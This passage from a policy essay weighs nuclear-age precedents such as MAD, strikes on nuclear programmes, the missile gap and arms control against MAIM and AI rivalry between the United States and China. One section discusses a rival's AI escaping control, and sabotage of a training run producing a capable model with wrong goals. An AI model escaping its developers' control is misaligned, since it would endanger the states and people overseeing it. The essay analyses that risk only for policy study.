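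This history makes MAD a poor example of wise restraint, but it also supports Mazarr. Both superpowers tried to escape mutual vulnerability and failed. Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues' volume, attributes this mostly to physics, since missile defence is difficult and a few warheads can do enormous damage. Physics does not keep AI projects vulnerable in the same way, because governments can disperse or bury their data centres. MAIM would therefore need a self-restraint that the superpowers never showed.

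Schelling's reasoning applies well to AI, and it counts against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). He asked whether either side could gain by striking before the other was ready, and MAIM works only if the answer is yes.

The United States might want an AI lead over China to back its promises to defend Japan and South Korea, just as it wanted a nuclear edge over the Soviet Union to back its promises to allies. The United States and China should each expect the other to keep looking for advantages even after agreeing to limits.

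### Trying to stop other countries' bombs

Governments have been trying to stop each other's nuclear programmes by force since the Second World War, and these attempts are a closer precedent for MAIM than MAD is. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes more than a dozen attacks and many others that governments considered but did not carry out.

Some American officials and commentators wanted to attack the Soviet Union in the 1950s, while its arsenal was small. In the early 1960s, Kennedy seriously considered using force against China's nuclear programme, with options including tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. The United States held back, partly because of the military burden, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

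According to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Kennedy feared that China's political system would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb. Less than eight years after China's first nuclear test, Nixon went to Beijing to improve relations. Washington had come close to risking a war over a bomb it turned out to be able to tolerate. A government that fears a rival's AI could similarly overestimate V, the expected loss in the rule for preventive attacks. The comparison is limited, though, because a Chinese bomb could never have disarmed the United States, and some people fear that superintelligence could.

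Plans to attack can also alarm the target. The Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, so Lin Biao's fear of attack that October had some basis. In the 1980s Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear sites during a crisis in 1984.

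Where governments did attack, the results varied.

| Target | What the attackers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy-water plant, 1942–44 | Allied commandos, bombers and saboteurs attacked a key supplier of Germany's programme | Bombing delayed production by a few months, and saboteurs later sank a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed it | Iraq began a more determined weapons effort and was close to a bomb by 1991 |
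| Iraqi sites, 1991 | American aircraft bombed them during the Gulf War | Many bombs missed, and some sites escaped because the United States did not know about them |
| Al-Kibar reactor, Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed it | Syria bulldozed the remains |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet virus damaged its centrifuges | Iran lost roughly 1,000 of some 9,000 machines and replaced them within months |
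| Iranian sites, 2025 and 2026 | Israel and the United States bombed them | The programme suffered heavy damage but survived |

The two strikes that most clearly succeeded on the day, against Osirak and al-Kibar, each hit a country that had concentrated its programme at one exposed site and was not close to a bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be much harder to stop because it had spread its facilities out, might be hiding others and had the experts to rebuild.

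Events have supported them. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had delayed Iran's programme by up to two years, while an early American intelligence assessment put the delay at months. International inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, most of the way to weapons grade. A second campaign followed in 2026. In November 2026, Perry World House concluded that American and Israeli efforts to destroy Iran's facilities and force it to give up its programme through negotiation had not succeeded so far. The missing uranium is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a hidden copy of a model's weights, because it is small, valuable and can survive the destruction of the facility that made it.

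In the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target is. A state that has barely begun may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A state halfway to a bomb may give up or try harder. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and the attack may persuade its leaders that they need a deterrent. The United States and China are both advanced in AI. On this evidence, an attack on either country's AI programme would delay it only briefly, and the country would then pursue it with more determination and hide it better.

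A short delay may matter more in AI, however. Iraq was not racing anyone to a bomb, so delaying its program only postponed the problem. In a race, a short halt can let the follower catch up, so the kind of sabotage that counted as a failure against Iran might look like a success, at least until the leader retaliated in kind.

Attackers have also targeted people. By Georgia Tech's count, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists working on nine national nuclear programmes. AI researchers would be easier to find than most nuclear scientists were, because many publish under their own names and work in well-known offices.

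### Who attacks, and whom

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collects the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. States were more likely to do so when they had already fought the target, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two had divergent foreign policies. The prospect of retaliation did not deter attackers, and fear of international condemnation did not seem to matter either. Other researchers later reproduced the estimate for past conflict from the same data, but did not test whether it holds under different assumptions.

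All three conditions hold for an American attack on a Chinese programme, since the two armies fought each other in Korea, but only two hold for a Chinese attack on an American programme. Based on these statistics, the United States is therefore more likely to attack than China.

The alarming result on retaliation should not carry over to two nuclear powers, because none of the targets in the data could answer with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann also looked at nuclear-armed targets, and the only attack he lists against one is Iraq's 1991 missile attack on Israel's Dimona plant, which missed. The data are better evidence about what makes a government want to attack than about whether Washington or Beijing would dare to.

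### Counting what a rival has

AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, and the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, points out that nobody may notice when a rival crosses the threshold to superintelligence. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion on paper filters, but a new AI model releases no such particles for rivals to detect.

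The nuclear record is less reassuring than this contrast implies. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. Some senior officials doubted the evidence from the filters until they saw more.

Later estimates, by contrast, were too high. In the mid-1950s American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960, but it built fewer than 200. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American officials forecast that it would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years, and Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still above the true figure of about four.

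Analysts overestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union had because they could not see them. They estimated how many its factories could make and assumed it would make that many. Anyone who judges a rival's AI by its chips and electricity supply risks the same mistake.

The bomber and missile gaps contributed to an American build-up, and the United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles even though the missile gap had turned out to be imaginary. But the errors did not cause a war, and Schelling's missile arithmetic suggests one reason. Suppose a state has 400 missiles, believes its rival has 400 too, and needs 100 survivors to retaliate. If the rival really has 800 and fires two at each missile, each with an even chance of destroying its target, 100 survive, so the state can still retaliate despite having counted only half of its rival's missiles.

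A government considering a preventive attack has no such margin. In the earlier example, raising its estimate of the rival's chance of dominance from 0.3 to 0.5 was enough to change its choice from restraint to attack. The estimate has to be right, and estimates of AI are likely to stay wrong for longer than estimates of missiles did, because satellites eventually settled the question of the missile gap but cannot show what a model can do.

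Nuclear thresholds were also not always as clear as a test explosion. Israel has never announced a nuclear test. American intelligence judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme four years earlier, although it was still enriching uranium that it could later use for bombs. Inspectors could at least measure how far Iran had enriched its uranium, so governments had a number to argue about. Rival AI powers have not agreed on any comparable measure.

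The objection about counting is therefore strong against MAIM but weak against deterrence by retaliation, which worked for decades with bad numbers.

### One technology in private hands

In Kreps and colleagues' volume, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" because military and civilian AI look alike and because AI is used so widely across the economy and the armed forces that close inspection would reveal far too much. Military and civilian nuclear technology also look alike, but a visit to a nuclear power station reveals almost nothing about the owner's tanks or aircraft, so states could tolerate inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Vaynman and Volpe think a similar agency for AI would fail.

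They also expect AI to make other weapons harder to recognise. An uncrewed warship can look like a cargo ship, and new software could turn a fleet of agricultural drones into a military one within hours.

Nuclear history shows that the first feature caused serious trouble even without the second. India prepared its 1974 test using a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and France built at least 63 weapons with plutonium from civilian power stations. IAEA safeguards on Iraq's Osirak reactor did not reassure Israel, which bombed it. Braut-Hegghammer reports recent evidence that Iraq had meant to learn from the reactor, not to use it to make plutonium for bombs. The raid pushed Iraq towards the weapons programme that Israel feared.

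The dead zone also covers less of AI than Vaynman and Volpe suggest. Advanced chips are a choke point, as the effect of American export controls on China's chip output has since shown. They argue that AI lacks the choke points of other technologies, citing DeepSeek's success despite those controls. Inspectors might also one day measure a project's computing without seeing the model. Limits on what models can do are probably in the dead zone, while limits on compute are near its edge.

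Vaynman and Volpe propose deliberately creating the missing differences. In the 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space rockets used similar launch sites. By the 1970s, the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos to protect them, while the space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. This let outsiders tell the two apart, though nobody did it to help arms control.

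In Vaynman and Volpe's proposed "AI cartel", military systems would have to carry cryptographic watermarks, run on distinct chips or isolated networks, and produce reasoning that auditors could follow. Members would withhold military AI and security guarantees from countries that refused to adopt these rules. Vaynman and Volpe model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters that requires safeguards on civilian nuclear trade. The group began as a way to keep commercial competition fair and took on proliferation later.

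Companies would have three reasons to join. They could charge more for certified products, as sellers of certified timber do. They would keep access to valuable markets, which is why the American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention when it faced possible losses of $600 million a year. They might also get government help with the cost of compliance.

Perry World House likewise sees some advantage in private control. Companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, and negotiators could refer to these more easily than to secret government programmes.

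Vaynman and Volpe admit that the cartel would work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long or gain much from cheating, and if the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its rivals. Rivals have least to fear under these conditions. If automated research could turn a lead of months into dominance, the cartel would probably collapse.

Watermarks can prove that a marked system is military, but not that an unmarked one is civilian. They would reveal little about a company's next general model, which may be what a rival fears most. The American use of Claude, a commercial model, in Iran suggests that military and civilian AI are becoming less separate. The cartel looks more useful for drones and warships, where it could stop a navy from mistaking a freighter for an attacker, than for the race to superintelligence.

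### A technology that keeps improving

By the late 1960s each superpower could destroy the other many times over, so extra warheads added little. Negotiators could freeze the numbers because a warhead did much the same thing from one decade to the next. New START kept the same limit of 1,550 deployed warheads on each side for all of its 15 years. A fixed cap on training compute would become less restrictive as algorithms improved. At the rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier illustration, after 15 years developers could train models under the same cap that would initially have needed 14 million times as much compute.

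Nuclear technology also kept changing. Missiles became far more accurate, and the Modern War Institute describes a continuing contest between hiding nuclear forces and finding them. It expects AI to speed up both sides of that contest, so that any lead is brief and hard to measure. But the harm that each superpower could expect to suffer levelled off, because enough weapons would survive whatever the other side invented.

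If Fearon is right that AI cannot disarm a large, well-hidden nuclear force, two nuclear-armed AI powers have already reached a plateau, because their models can keep improving without either becoming able to conquer the other. They can still lose trade, influence and smaller wars, and there is no sign of a plateau in those areas.

Change may also be slower than the release of new models suggests. Perry World House argues that how fast armed forces can absorb AI matters more than the pace of invention, so agreements made now could stay relevant for years. The Modern War Institute similarly notes that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread. This argument is good for armies, which have to retrain people and buy equipment, but weak for cyberattacks and AI research, where a better model is useful at once.

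Fixed numerical limits therefore carry over poorly to AI. The idea that a state can have enough weapons to be safe is more applicable, as long as AI does not undermine the command systems that retaliation depends on.

### A danger that rivals share

A government can lose control of nuclear weapons through theft, a false alarm or a disobedient officer, but the weapons have no aims of their own. The Modern War Institute points out that nuclear security is essentially about controlling people, while AI safety also requires controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

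This danger gives governments another reason to attack a rival. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will dominate it and a separate 15 per cent chance that the rival's AI will escape control, and fears both equally. Under the earlier rule, an attack is worthwhile when the danger exceeds 40 per cent, so the two dangers together justify an attack but the first alone does not. A trustworthy promise of restraint would remove only the first danger. A government that believed the promise might therefore still attack if it thought the rival was likely enough to lose control of its AI.

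Sabotage could also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The Modern War Institute warns that corrupted data or false signals could damage the part of a system that keeps it aligned with its owner's aims. A state that secretly interfered with a rival's training run to make the model useless might instead produce a capable one with the wrong goals. The Institute suggests that, for this reason, nuclear powers might come to treat some kinds of tampering as off limits.

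The nuclear age offers some precedents for cooperation. Gavin notes that the superpowers worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb while preparing to fight each other. In the early 1960s American officials shared information about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of warheads, hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Better control of Chinese AI systems could make Americans safer, as locks on Soviet warheads did.

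Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if other agreements fail, because it would make it more likely that whoever builds advanced AI first knows how to control it. The comparison with locks on nuclear warheads is imperfect, because a lock does not make a warhead more destructive, while research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better weapon. Governments could begin with tests for dangerous behaviour, which give less away to rivals.

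Leaders have also had no event like Hiroshima to convince them that superintelligence is a real possibility. Rendall and colleagues expect many to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes a preventive war less likely but governments slower to take precautions.

### What carries over to each kind of stability

**First-strike stability.** Nuclear reasoning applies almost unchanged when AI helps a state attack nuclear forces, because the targets are still missiles and submarines. It applies poorly to attacks on AI programmes, which leave the rival's missiles in place. The history of attacks on nuclear programmes is a better guide to those attacks.

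Secure nuclear forces may even encourage smaller attacks. Gavin describes the stability–instability paradox, in which states that feel sure of avoiding nuclear war take more risks short of it. India and Pakistan both have nuclear weapons, yet in May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan during a conflict that lasted only days. Two AI powers with secure deterrents might similarly feel free to sabotage each other's laboratories.

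**Crisis stability.** Schelling's account of reciprocal fear transfers best to AI, because it depends on what each side believes about the other, whether they fear a missile launch or a laboratory breakthrough. Gavin questions how much it explains even about nuclear rivals. He finds little historical evidence that accidents or runaway escalation mainly caused modern wars. Schelling's generation thought that mobilisation timetables had forced Europe into war in 1914, but most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices. The attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the Americans tactically, but both governments had known for months that war was likely.

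This is a good reason not to blame every war on haste, but weaker evidence that haste is safe. Even if the chance of nuclear war had been nearly 4 per cent a year since the Soviet test of 1949, the world would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 2026 without one. Leaders before 1945 also had days or weeks to decide, while a government that thinks its rival's AI is about to cripple its command system may have much less time.

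The nuclear model is least reliable on arms-race stability. Gavin cites an official history of the superpower competition, based on classified documents, that largely ruled out arms racing as the explanation for each side's choice of weapons. He also notes that Britain and France had the most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century without going to war with each other. AI may fit the textbook picture of two governments reacting to each other even less well, because companies would keep competing for customers even if both governments stopped racing.

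The reward for winning the race is also different. China tested its first nuclear weapon 19 years after the United States did and could still deter an attack, so coming late to nuclear weapons was tolerable. Whether coming second in AI would be tolerable depends on how quickly the loser could catch up.

Gavin attributes the Cold War peace more to politics than to weapons. In 1963, while the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority, the superpowers reached an implicit bargain in which Washington kept West Germany from getting its own bomb and Moscow dropped its demands over West Berlin. Relations deteriorated in the 1970s, after the arms treaties. A comparable bargain between Washington and Beijing would have to begin with Taiwan, which could draw them into a war and makes most of the chips they are competing for.
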